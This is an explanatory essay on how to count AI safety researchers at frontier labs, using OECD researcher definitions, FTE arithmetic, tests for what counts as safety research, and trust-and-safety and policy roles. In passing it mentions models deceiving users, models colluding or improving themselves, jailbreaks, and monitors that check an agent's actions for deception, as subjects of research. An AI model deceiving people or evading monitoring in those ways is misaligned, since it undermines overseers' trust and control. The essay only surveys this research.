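# Who counts as an AI safety researcher when classifying lab staff by role

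## What it means to count a lab's safety researchers

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ people to make those models safe. Several outsiders have tried to count these people, and their published counts for the same few companies range from under a hundred to several hundred.

Some of that spread comes from guesswork, and some comes from counting at different times, because the labs grow quickly. Much of the rest comes from differences over whose job qualifies. A scientist who studies why a model deceives its users clearly counts. But a lab also employs people who write rules against using the model for fraud, keep intruders off its servers, or talk to regulators, and its managers may describe all of them as working on safety. Whether they are counted depends on the inclusion rule, which is the stated test for who counts as a safety researcher.

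### Who makes the counts

The people who publish these numbers are mostly forum analysts, journalists and research institutes, and they use them for different purposes. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, wanted to measure how fast the whole field was growing, so he listed about 70 organisations and estimated the technical safety staff at each. His estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind add up to 85. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, argues that the labs invest next to nothing in safety roles compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. Her rough estimate is that the people working on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight".

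The forum post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* starts from the question of what share of a lab's research should go to safety. It first measures the actual share and compares it with a ranking common in the author's circle, which puts Anthropic ahead of DeepMind and OpenAI. The post warns at the outset that the measurement is accurate but may have only a doubtful connection to what people care about. The same warning could apply to counts of safety staff.

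These purposes call for different rules. To track growth, an analyst most needs to apply the same rule every year, even if it is slightly wrong. To rank companies, the analyst needs a rule that gives the same count whether a lab  puts its safety researchers in one large department or spreads them across product teams. An argument that safety is neglected relies on a fraction, and the denominator matters as much as the numerator.

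Readers often have to search for the criteria behind a count. McAleese stated them only in the comments, after someone found the figures for Anthropic and DeepMind surprisingly small and asked who was included. McAleese replied that the count includes teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

### What the companies disclose

Outsiders normally don't have a list of a lab's staff sorted by function. The best chance of an official one came in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public and had to describe itself in detail to the US securities regulator. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. At the start of November it amended the filing to add third-quarter results and, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), new text on AI safety.

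The press reported a single staff figure from this filing, a total for the whole company. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), puts it at about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, and doesn't break it down by function. An outsider can use that total to work out revenue per employee, but not how many employees do alignment research or sell subscriptions.

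So people outside the labs reconstruct the list. Palazzolo (2026), a journalist at the technology news site The Information, compiles an organisation chart of Anthropic by department. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, analysed the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google DeepMind were advertising. Job advertisements have the advantage of coming from the company itself, but they show where a lab is growing, and its existing staff may be distributed quite differently.

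### The functions inside a lab

Companies name and divide roles differently, but most of the staff an analyst has to classify belong to one of ten functions.

| Function | What its staff do |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Train the base model on very large amounts of text and other data |
| Post-training | Train the base model further, on examples, ratings and tasks, until it works as an assistant or agent |
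| Alignment | Research how to make models pursue what their developers or users intend |
| Interpretability | Study the computations inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does |
| Evaluations | Measure what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it could help someone do serious harm |
| Safeguards | Build and run the filters, monitors and account checks that limit misuse of the released product |
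| Security | Protect the company's systems from intruders, and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft |
| Policy | Deal with governments and draft the company's positions and commitments on AI risk |
| Product | Build the apps and programming interfaces through which customers use the model |
| Sales | Find customers and help them put the model to work |

Almost everyone would include alignment staff in a count of safety researchers and exclude sales staff. People disagree about the roles in between, and about post-training, where the same team may teach a model to write better code and to refuse dangerous requests.

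A technical job also doesn't by itself place a person in a technical function. Epoch AI found that sales-related hiring had risen sharply at both Anthropic and OpenAI, with the rise concentrated in technical roles that help client companies deploy AI. Someone in such a role may write code all day and still be counted in the last row.

### Who is a researcher

A person's function settles only the "safety" half of the phrase "safety researcher". "Researcher" has an established definition because government statisticians have long had to count researchers across companies and universities that use job titles in incompatible ways. Their common standard is the *Frascati Manual 2015* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries. The manual has supplied the definition of research and development (R&D) for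 more than half a century. More than 120 experts from nearly 40 countries and international organisations worked on the current edition, according to the OECD's *Glossary, Annexes and Complementary Material*.

This standard defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge". They may produce theories, models, techniques or software. Technicians take part in research by applying existing concepts and methods and by operating research equipment, normally under a researcher's supervision. Other supporting staff include everyone else who directly serves a research project, such as craftsmen and secretaries. All three classes make up "R&D personnel", so technicians count as research staff but not as researchers.

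Classification depends on the tasks a person performs. The OECD warns statisticians against relying solely on job position, formal qualifications, seniority or type of employment. Someone hired as a researcher counts as a technician for any project they spend doing a technician's tasks. A technician who does a researcher's tasks counts as a researcher, even without a degree.

Managers who plan and manage the scientific and technical side of the work count as researchers, whether or not they run experiments themselves. Those who mainly handle money, personnel and general administration count as supporting staff, but only if they serve the research directly. In the OECD's example, an accountant who works solely for one research team counts as that team's supporting staff, while the general accounting branch of a large firm does not count at all, even though it manages the budgets of several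 research projects.

Doctoral students doing research count as researchers. An institution counts them as internal staff if it pays them to do research, and as external personnel if they work on its projects with outside funding or, in some circumstances, no funding. It leaves students who pursue only independent research out of its personnel count, even if they have a grant. Master's students count as researchers only if they receive some payment for the research, or if the research part of their studies is large and easy to separate from the teaching.

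The manual has nothing on AI labs, but its tests carry over to the jobs that cause trouble there.

Research engineers are the hardest to classify. The OECD lists conducting experiments and developing software among the typical tasks of researchers, and carrying out experiments and preparing computer programs among those of technicians. The difference is who conceives the work. An engineer who decides which experiment would distinguish two explanations of a model's behaviour, builds it and interprets the result is a researcher, while one who builds the same experiment to a colleague's specification is a technician, however skilled or well paid. At a frontier lab, one person may do both in a week, and outsiders can rarely tell how much time goes to each.

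A team manager who chooses the research questions and reviews the experimental designs counts as a researcher. If the job shrinks to hiring, performance reviews and budget requests, the manager counts as supporting staff, even under the same title.

A program manager, who keeps schedules and tracks dependencies between teams, usually counts as supporting staff when attached to one research group. In a central office that serves the whole company, the same person is like someone in the general accounting branch and is not counted. However, program managers who actually plan the technical content of the research count as researchers.

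A fellow who designs and runs a study is a researcher, even on a six-month contract. The short contract does affect whether the fellow counts as the lab's own staff and what fraction of a person the fellow adds to the total.

### Headcount and full-time equivalents

For the second of those matters the OECD asks for two numbers. Headcount is the number of people, each counted as one whatever share of their time goes to the work. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is a unit of working time equal to one person working full time for the period, normally a year. The manual's formula comes to

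FTE = F + H / S

where F is the number of people working full time on research, H is the total hours that everyone else spends on it, and S is the standard hours of one full-time worker. If ten people work full time on safety research, others contribute 3,600 hours between them, and a standard year is 1,800 hours, the total is 12 FTE. The contributors of those 3,600 hours might be three people or thirty.

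The OECD's reason for wanting both numbers applies closely to labs. Some people do research as their main job and others as a sideline, so counting only the first group would understate the effort, and counting everyone who ever helps would overstate it. To exclude trivial cases, the OECD says that anyone below about 0.1 FTE, roughly 20 working days a year, should normally be left out of both totals. No one can count as more than 1 FTE, however many hours they work.

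A headcount also depends on when people are counted. An analyst can count the people present on a given day, the average number over a year, or everyone who worked at the lab at any point in the year. The OECD prefers the given day, because the last method makes it easy to count people twice. A fellow who works full time from January to June counts as 0.5 FTE for the year, but as zero in a headcount taken on 31 December and as one in a headcount of everyone who worked there that year.

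An invented safety team shows how far these choices go before anyone has argued about what safety means.

| Members of an invented team | Class | Headcount on 31 December | FTE for the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two research scientists, full time | Researcher | 2 | 2.0 |
| Two research engineers who design their own experiments | Researcher | 2 | 2.0 |
| Two research engineers who build what others specify | Technician | 2 | 2.0 |
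| A manager who directs this team's science half the time and a product team the other half | Researcher | 1 | 0.5 |
| A program manager who works only for this team | Supporting staff | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two fellows, one from January to June, one from July to December | Researcher | 1 | 1.0 |
| A post-training scientist who gives the team 30% of the year | Researcher | 1 | 0.3 |
| A security engineer who helps for ten days | Below the floor | 0 | 0 |

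By the OECD's method the team has 7 researchers by headcount and 5.8 by FTE. With technicians and supporting staff the figures are 10 and 8.8. An analyst who counted everyone who had anything to do with the team that year would report 12, and one who looked only for the title "research scientist" would report 2. (The method itself creaks a little here. The OECD wants everyone in the FTE total to appear in the headcount too, and the fellow who left in June appears only in the first.)

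National statisticians can get such figures from questionnaires that firms fill in, but people counting lab staff from outside don't have these. McAleese's figures are labelled FTE, but they come from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, followed by what McAleese calls an intuitive guess. Because the rule counts only teams working full-time on safety, the result is close to a headcount of those teams and leaves out the 0.3 of a post-training scientist's time spent on safety.

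### Five choices in every rule

To count a lab's safety researchers, an analyst has to decide, whether or not they write the rule down, which work counts, which harms it must address, how much of a person's time it must take, what employment status the person must have, and which total to compare the count with.

Analysts use roughly two rules to decide which staff count as safety researchers. Under the narrow rule, they count only people doing technical research on alignment and closely related problems. Under the broad rule, they also count some or all of the staff in security, policy, testing, and trust and safety, the function that writes and enforces rules against abuse of a product. McAleese keeps one list for technical work and another for governance, policy and advocacy. OpenAI and DeepMind appear on both, so a reader who wants the broad figure for either lab can add its two entries.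 That is a good reason to publish the parts separately, whichever rule the analyst prefers.

Counts of safety researchers tend not to state which harms they cover. Olson's worries include errors and damage to users' mental health, so a count based on them would presumably include a specialist in how chatbots affect distressed people. One of McAleese's commenters had a much narrower focus on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. McAleese had estimated about 50 FTE for the whole field in 2015, but the commenter recalled at most 30 people researching existential risk at the time and asked who the others were. The gap was partly due to McAleese's method, which gave each organisation its present size for every year since its founding and so credited DeepMind with 30 safety staff in 2010. The commenter was still right to ask, because people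 who agree on who works at a lab can disagree on how many of them are safety researchers if they worry about different harms.

McAleese concedes that counting only full-time safety staff could substantially understate the effort at a big lab, because large numbers of others may work on safety some of the time. But almost anyone who trains a model will at some point fix a behaviour that could hurt someone, so a count with no minimum share of time would come to include nearly the whole technical staff. The OECD's minimum of a tenth of a year is one workable threshold, though outsiders can seldom estimate people's time precisely enough to apply it.

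Employment status determines how fellows, contractors and consultants are counted. The OECD counts outside workers as external personnel if they are fully integrated into the firm's own research projects, and asks for them to be reported separately from employees. A contractor who works with the evaluations team for a year is part of the lab's research staff. If a lab hires a testing company to probe a model before release and the contract doesn't specify which individuals will do the work, the lab is buying a service and the testers are not part of its research staff. Consultants who divide their time between two labs appear in both headcounts, so adding the headcounts together counts jobs rather than people. FTE figures largely avoid this problem because each lab should claim only its own share of the consultant's year.

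The last choice is the denominator, which can change the percentage a lot even if the safety team stays the same. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to Palazzolo's chart, and the company reported about 5,300 at the end of September. A hypothetical safety staff of 100 would be 3.3% of the first total and 1.9% of the second. Many of the new employees may have had little to do with research. Epoch AI found that over about a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. An analyst who wants to know how a lab divides its scientific talent should therefore compare safety researchers with all researchers. Company-wide headcount is easier to find, but a percentage based on it reflects what sort of business the lab has become.

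Neither total measures resources. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes's report on the filing. A team with 5% of the researchers could use 1% of the computing or 20% of it, and the staff count would be the same.

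## What makes research "safety" research

The OECD's manual helps decide who is a researcher, but no equivalent exists for "safety". The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University wanted to track AI safety publications but found no authoritative definition of the subject, so it wrote its own. Others have also written their own definitions, and these differ.

Definitions of safety research combine four tests. Under a topic test, research counts if it falls within a listed area, such as interpretability. Under a purpose test, it counts if the researcher or the team intends it to reduce risk, and under an effect test, if it does reduce risk. The fourth test concerns which harms are included, which may be only catastrophes or may also cover bias, error and everyday misuse.

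### Jacob Coxon and three other cases

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote: "I spent the last three years doing pretraining research at both OpenAI and Anthropic." He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Pretraining gives a model most of its general ability, so research on it is normally capabilities work.

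The post drew 159 million views, and journalists had to tell their readers who Coxon was. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) accurately called him an Anthropic researcher. Newton mentioned an earlier resignation by "a fellow safety researcher", and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* described a colleague who shared the worry as "another Anthropic AI safety specialist". The words "fellow" and "another" imply that Coxon was a safety researcher too, though probably neither writer intended this.

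Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Both worked at the same company and had much the same fear, but only Hubinger was employed to research it.

Three hypothetical colleagues are useful to compare. The first is an interpretability researcher who works out how a model does arithmetic, enjoys the puzzle and has no view on catastrophic risk. The second measures whether a model rates job applicants differently by race. The third is an alignment researcher who spends two years on a method to stop models deceiving their users, but it fails.

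### Topic

The topic test is the easiest for an outsider to apply, because it takes only a list of areas and some evidence of what a person works on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) uses one to classify papers. It focuses on "safe AI development", defined as "developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". It describes this as related to alignment but broader, since alignment generally means making a system act as its developer intends. For example, an assistant that designs weapons as its developer intended is aligned in this sense but isn't safe.

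To apply the definition, Delaney and colleagues drew up 11 research approaches from existing agendas and conversations with experts. They then sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these papers, 39% were on better ways of training models on human feedback, 24% on mechanistic interpretability, 13% on robustness to unusual inputs and 11% on safety evaluations.

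They also deliberately excluded fixing systems already in use, making models harder to steal, and making the society around AI more resilient, among other things, though they describe all of these as potentially valuable for reducing AI risk. Their definition could therefore exclude a security engineer whose work they consider important.

McAleese counts teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability", a criterion based on topic and time. Because it names interpretability separately, the researcher who studies arithmetic qualifies regardless of motive, as long as the whole team does such work. Delaney and colleagues' list also covers that researcher, along with the alignment researcher. Coxon fits neither the criterion nor the list. The list also excludes the colleague who measures racial bias, though a different list could easily include bias.

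The test is only as good as the list. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that houses ETO, warns in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* that the categories it uses there don't cover every type of safety work. Even a single entry can be ambiguous. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings of "mechanistic" among interpretability researchers. The strictest technical meaning requires a causal claim about how the model works, while a looser one covers any study of the model's internals. The other two refer to a particular community of researchers and to the entire interpretability field. An analyst who lists "mechanistic interpretability" without choosing among these meanings could reasonably include or exclude the same person.

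ETO handled such ambiguity by having CSET staff label articles as safety research or not, revising the definition over several rounds, and then training a classifier on their labels. This makes the judgements more consistent but no less debatable.

### Purpose

In a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, Grace and colleagues described safety research by its purpose, as work aimed primarily at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than at improving capabilities. They excluded any reduction in risk that more capable systems would bring anyway. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues dropped the condition about aims in a similar 2019 survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They described AI safety to respondents as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend.

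The share of respondents who wanted safety to be prioritized more rose from 47% to 68%, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the change of definition may partly explain the increase. The change also affects how staff are classified, since someone who trains a model to follow instructions better, purely so that customers will pay more for it, is doing safety research by the 2019 wording but not by the 2016 one.

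In the literature review *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) applied a purpose test to papers. They searched databases for AI papers with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", followed citations from influential papers, and found 2,783 candidates, of which they kept 383, about one in seven. They excluded papers that gave no clear need for safe AI as part of their motivation, weren't mainly about AI, or applied only to one narrow domain. It is unclear how many failed on motivation alone, but a topic search clearly brings in many papers that a reader with the full text would reject.

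Authors explain in a paper's introduction why they did the work, but a staff list includes no such explanation for the people on it. An analyst has to decide whether the person's purpose or the job's purpose matters.

Coxon's case is a good reason to classify researchers by the job's purpose rather than their own motives. If personal conviction were the test, he would count as a safety researcher alongside Hubinger, at least by the time he left. But nobody set up a pretraining project to prevent extinction, and the research would have been the same if he had never worried about extinction. A rule based on private conviction would also reclassify people whenever they changed their minds, even if the lab's work stayed the same.

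By the same reasoning, the interpretability researcher's work has a safety purpose if the lab created the team to find out whether its models can be trusted. A test of personal purpose would exclude this researcher, who is motivated by curiosity rather than safety. If the lab had created the team to make models faster, the work would not have a safety purpose, even if the team used the same tools.

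General statements about the field can't settle this. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two interpretability communities, one mechanistic and one that grew out of language processing, and asserts that both have AI safety as their goal. Even if that is true of the communities, it may be false of many members. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, but readers can't tell from this why each of its 27 authors took up interpretability.

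Classifying research by its team's stated purpose also has a weakness, because a company can describe a team however it likes. But an outsider can at least compare the description with what the team publishes.

### Effect

Safety research shouldn't be defined by whether it makes AI less dangerous, even though people care about it because they hope it will. Nobody can tell whether the work will succeed in time to classify the people doing it. This test would also mean that the alignment researcher whose method looked promising for two years and then failed was never a safety researcher. That would be absurd, just as it would be to leave people whose drugs don't work out of a count of cancer researchers.

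The effect test is also too broad. If a better-trained model makes fewer dangerous mistakes, its pretraining team has reduced some risk, and this is the kind of benefit that the 2016 survey definition excluded. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates safety from capabilities research, and the test is especially hard to apply to work that advances both. Even Coxon might pass because of his resignation, although resigning isn't research. It drew a great deal of attention to extinction risk and could conceivably do more to reduce it than a year of experiments would have.

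The effect of an interpretability researcher's work on safety depends on what others do with the results. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the hope that someone who knows the procedure a model follows can better predict and steer its behaviour. A discovery about how a model does arithmetic might lead to a tool for catching deception, or it might lead to nothing.

Effect is worth asking about when someone decides which research to fund, but it is a poor way to classify the people doing it.

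### Range of harms

All of these tests leave open which risks count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers, give the widest answer. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". This test is based on purpose and sets no minimum size of harm, so bias, loss of privacy and economic damage count alongside terrorism and AI systems that escape control. They conclude that labs shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

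Their definition excludes research on whether anyone has the right to govern by algorithm, which concerns legitimacy, and research on how to compensate people whom an algorithm has wronged, which concerns justice. It also excludes work on using AI to make people's lives better, because that work is not about harm.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda by Critch and Krueger, is at the other end. It covers only existential risk. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that they neglect many other safety and social problems, and they decline to argue that existential safety should override other priorities. Delaney and colleagues, who focus on "large-scale" risks, fall somewhere in between.

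Whether a colleague who measures racial bias counts as a safety researcher depends almost entirely on this choice of definition. For Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the colleague fully qualifies. An analyst who worries only about extinction would place the colleague in a different field, often called AI ethics.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied how separate AI ethics and AI safety research are in practice. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences, and 1,780 safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, meaning low on both scores, while 59 papers scored high on both.

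The exact figure deserves some caution. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, their agreement with the model was moderate at first and became substantial only after they read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. They also assumed that every paper belonged to one side or the other. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score may just mean that an author had no reason to discuss the other field. Still, the gap is so large that it would probably remain even if many papers were mislabelled.

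The study also found that the fields share many problems, including misuse, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. Ethics researchers often want explanations that people can act on, for example after being refused a loan, whereas safety researchers more often want to monitor or control the model. So you can't tell from the subject alone which field an interpretability researcher belongs to.

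With these definitions, the four cases come out as follows.

| Case | Topic | Purpose of the job | Effect | Range of harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon, in pretraining | Out | Out | Uncertain, and any benefit may come from resigning | Makes no difference |
| Interpretability researcher with no view on catastrophe | In | In, if the lab set up the team for safety | Depends on later use | Makes little difference |
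| Researcher measuring racial bias | Out, unless the list includes bias | In, if any AI harm counts | In, if the work reduces bias | Decides the case |
| Alignment researcher whose method fails | In | In | Out | Makes little difference |

The most workable way to count staff is to classify them by research topic, use their team's purpose to settle doubtful cases, and state openly which harms are covered. This method excludes Coxon, includes the alignment researcher, and usually includes the interpretability researcher. It doesn't settle whether to include the bias researcher, because that disagreement is as much about values as about classification.

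### The argument for a narrow rule

People who favour the narrow rule usually argue from the severity of the risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, on the concern that people might build autonomous agents much more intelligent than themselves, with conflicting goals, and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. If that is the main danger, only the people trying to prevent it should count as safety researchers.

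Many researchers don't accept the forecast, though, and a rule based on it may put them off. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review lists three dangers in tying safety to existential risk. Doing so may exclude people who are committed to safety but approach it differently, lead the public to think that safety is only about extinction, and make those who doubt the forecast resist safety measures in general. These are good reasons not to call the narrow group "AI safety" without qualification. But people who doubt the forecast can still count the researchers working on extinction risk.

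The next premise is that this danger needs its own research, which work on everyday harms won't provide. The 2026 study gives this some support, because problems such as AI systems improving themselves or colluding with one another came up mostly in the safety papers.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that much of it could apply to harms of any size. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. A researcher who claims that an experiment on today's models reduces the risk of a future catastrophe must also assume that its lessons will carry over to future models. Two people could run the same experiment, and only the one who stated that assumption would look like a safety researcher. This is a serious problem for a narrow rule based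 on stated purpose, but less of a problem for one based on topic, which would classify both people the same way.

The last premise is that the count should be useful. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from insulting customers, so a count that includes such work could be high even if hardly anyone studied less profitable problems. Delaney and colleagues wanted to help funders find such gaps, but they classified papers and did not propose a rule for classifying staff.

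Their results also suggest that a narrow total can hide neglected topics almost as well as a broad one. The researchers thought companies had too little incentive to pursue model organisms of misalignment (small demonstrations of deception and similar behaviour), safety by design, and the safety of many AI systems interacting. Together these accounted for 3 of the 80 papers. The largest category was human feedback, which also makes products more useful. Finding out what the labs are neglecting requires separate figures for each topic.

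### The argument for a broad rule

Harding and Kirk-Giannini begin the opposite case by arguing that AI safety is united by the aim of preventing harm from AI, and that research on bias shares this aim. Philosophers who ask whether intelligent agents would seek power and engineers who build detectors for unusual inputs both belong to the field because of this aim, although they have little else in common.

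An opponent can cite the 2026 study as evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly don't behave as members of one field. That doesn't contradict Harding and Kirk-Giannini, whose paper is about the concept of safety people ought to use and who complain that current practice falls short of it. But a headcount describes current practice. If a lab's bias researchers and alignment researchers have different managers and never read each other's papers, they aren't one research effort, even if a headcount adds them together.

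Another part of the argument is that any line between catastrophic and ordinary harms is arbitrary, because many feared catastrophes are larger versions of familiar problems. For example, a permanent loss of democratic control could grow out of the misinformation that ethics researchers already study.

This holds for some risks more than others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves write that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. The skills also differ. Of the 59 papers in the 2026 study that combined the two fields most fully, none addressed robustness against hostile inputs. A somewhat arbitrary line can still be useful, like the OECD's minimum of a tenth of a year.

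Another premise is that a broad definition leads to less harm. If people judge every project by how much harm it is likely to prevent, the best work gets funded and governments hear from all the relevant experts. If the definition covers only catastrophes, research on present harms is passed over regardless of its merit, and companies can claim to care about safety while resisting regulation of their current products.

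The obvious worry about the broad rule is that work on catastrophes would get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect that it doesn't. That is a fair answer for a field deciding what to fund, but it doesn't help someone counting staff, because a headcount gives every person the same weight. A lab could hire 50 people to study offensive language, lose 10 from its alignment team, and report that its safety research staff had grown by 40. The broad rule makes this kind of public relations easy, which its supporters would dislike as much as anyone.

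The three premises together support only a broad view of harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define which research projects belong to AI safety, and their definition would include a lab's researchers on bias, privacy and misinformation. It wouldn't include a moderator who bans fraudsters or a lobbyist who negotiates with a ministry, because neither is doing research in the OECD's sense. To include them, an analyst needs the extra premise that protecting people from AI matters more than producing new knowledge when deciding whom to count. That position is reasonable, but the total would then be a count of safety staff rather than safety researchers.

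## Trust-and-safety and policy staff

Trust and safety is an older occupation than AI safety. Social networks and online marketplaces needed people to deal with fraud, harassment and illegal content. Their professional body, the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), puts their number at more than 100,000 worldwide. McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field, including policy and advocacy, had about 1,100 FTE in 2025. Few of the 100,000 can work at frontier labs, but an analyst who treats the two occupations as one is still combining AI safety with a much larger field.

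### Layers of trust-and-safety work

TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* divides a basic team into policy staff, who set the rules, and enforcement staff, who find violations and respond with warnings, removals or blocks. Companies draw the boundary differently, and some put part of this work in another department. TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* lists a dozen functions, including sales and advertiser support, which TSPA says people don't usually regard as trust and safety.

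Four layers are enough to classify lab staff. The table below applies them to an invented case in which a lab wants to stop its model from helping people make a toxin.

| Layer | What one person does about the toxin | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enforcement and review | Reads the conversations that a filter has flagged and closes accounts | Out | In, if the rule covers all trust-and-safety staff |
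| Policy writing | Decides which questions about toxins a chemistry student may ask | Out | Usually in |
| Engineering | Trains the classifier (a model that detects abuse) and keeps it running | Usually out | In |
| Research on new safeguards | Looks for a way to train classifiers that resist tricks nobody has tried yet | Disputed | In |

In TSPA's account of enforcement, operations staff read flagged content and manage the outside firms that moderate for a company, while other employees answer requests from the police or trace networks of abusers. This last function is called "Threat Discovery and Research", but its staff research who is abusing the platform and how they operate, which they could do very well without learning anything about how to build a safer model.

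Trust-and-safety engineers build models that detect violations automatically, along with the tools that reviewers use. Labs hire engineers for this kind of work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes a team that builds platforms for measuring risk and enforcing safeguards in products already in use. By the OECD's test, these engineers are researchers only if they invent new methods rather than apply known ones.

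Some job counts merge these layers with quite different work. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article, sorts the vacancies at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by function, using an AI coding tool. It groups AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering in one "safety" category, and puts alignment and interpretability under "research". Anthropic had the most open safety roles by this count, but the category leaves out the people the narrow rule is meant to count. The writer did notice that OpenAI's vacancies in the category were for traditional security rather than AI safety.

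### Research on new safeguards

Someone who looks for better ways to train classifiers is plainly a researcher, so the only question is whether their research is close enough to alignment to meet the narrow rule.

Two of the definitions already discussed suggest that work on preventing misuse counts as safety research. Delaney and colleagues include large-scale misuse among their risks and robustness among their research approaches. When asked which risks the count covered, McAleese said that it included work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and that this work addressed both misuse and misalignment.

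The case against including such researchers is that alignment concerns what the model is trying to do, whereas here the problem is the user. A model that explains how to make a toxin because someone asked may be doing what that person intended. The safeguard might be a separate filter that leaves the model unchanged. A company might also pay for this research for ordinary commercial and legal reasons, even if nobody there worried about catastrophe.

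However, the methods used in trust-and-safety work and AI safety research overlap. A classifier that checks conversations for signs of a malicious user has much in common with one that checks an AI agent's actions for signs of deception. If a researcher spends the spring on the first and the autumn on the second, it would be odd to classify them as a safety researcher only in the autumn.

Some jobs combine alignment research and safeguards work from the start. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Researcher, Safety Oversight* is for a role on a team that aims to make fundamental advances in overseeing frontier models and to use those advances to keep released models safe. The topics include robustness and scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise models whose work they can't easily check themselves. Scalable oversight is a standard alignment topic, and applying the results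 to released models is safeguards work. An outsider can't tell from the advertisement how much time the researcher would spend on each.

Including these researchers under a narrow rule makes more sense than excluding them, provided the rule covers catastrophic misuse and the researchers develop methods rather than just adjust existing filters. An analyst concerned only with AI systems that escape human control could reasonably leave out those who work purely on misuse, but should say so, because readers will probably expect "technical safety" to include them.

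Team names don't reliably identify safety researchers. The newsletter writer describes Anthropic's Safeguards team as machine-learning engineers who build safety into the company's products. But Anthropic has also had a Safeguards Research team, whose head, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February 2026, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). An analyst who classified staff by whether their team's name included "Safeguards" would either miss the researchers or count the engineers as well.

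### Kinds of policy work

"Policy" is an even looser word than "safety". At a lab it can mean lobbying, setting rules for customers, doing academic research on governance, or writing the documents that explain the company's precautions.

Lobbying and public affairs staff are the easiest to classify. According to TSPA, public policy and communications staff maintain relations with governments, regulators and campaign groups, and run campaigns to influence opinion about the platform. They don't do research, so the narrow rule excludes them, and only a very broad rule would include them. Their titles can still mislead. OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety* works in the communications department, shaping how journalists, policymakers and others understand the company's safety research. A search of job titles for "research" and "safety" would match this one more readily than those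 of many alignment researchers.

Usage policy sets out what customers may do with the product, and writing it is much like the policy work that TSPA describes. Labs also employ people to write rules for the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* works on a team that tries to align model behaviour with human values and norms and sets criteria for judging how well models reason about safety. The work ranges from catastrophic risk to mental health and the safety of teenagers.

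Writing policy on how a model should behave comes closer to alignment than any other policy writing, because someone has to decide what the behavior should be before anyone can train it. In another advertisement for model policy work, OpenAI asks for someone who can write policy that supports training, learn from the model's failures, do longer-term safety research and contribute to published safety reports. An FTE count could include the research share of this job, but a headcount under the narrow rule would include the person only if research is the main part.

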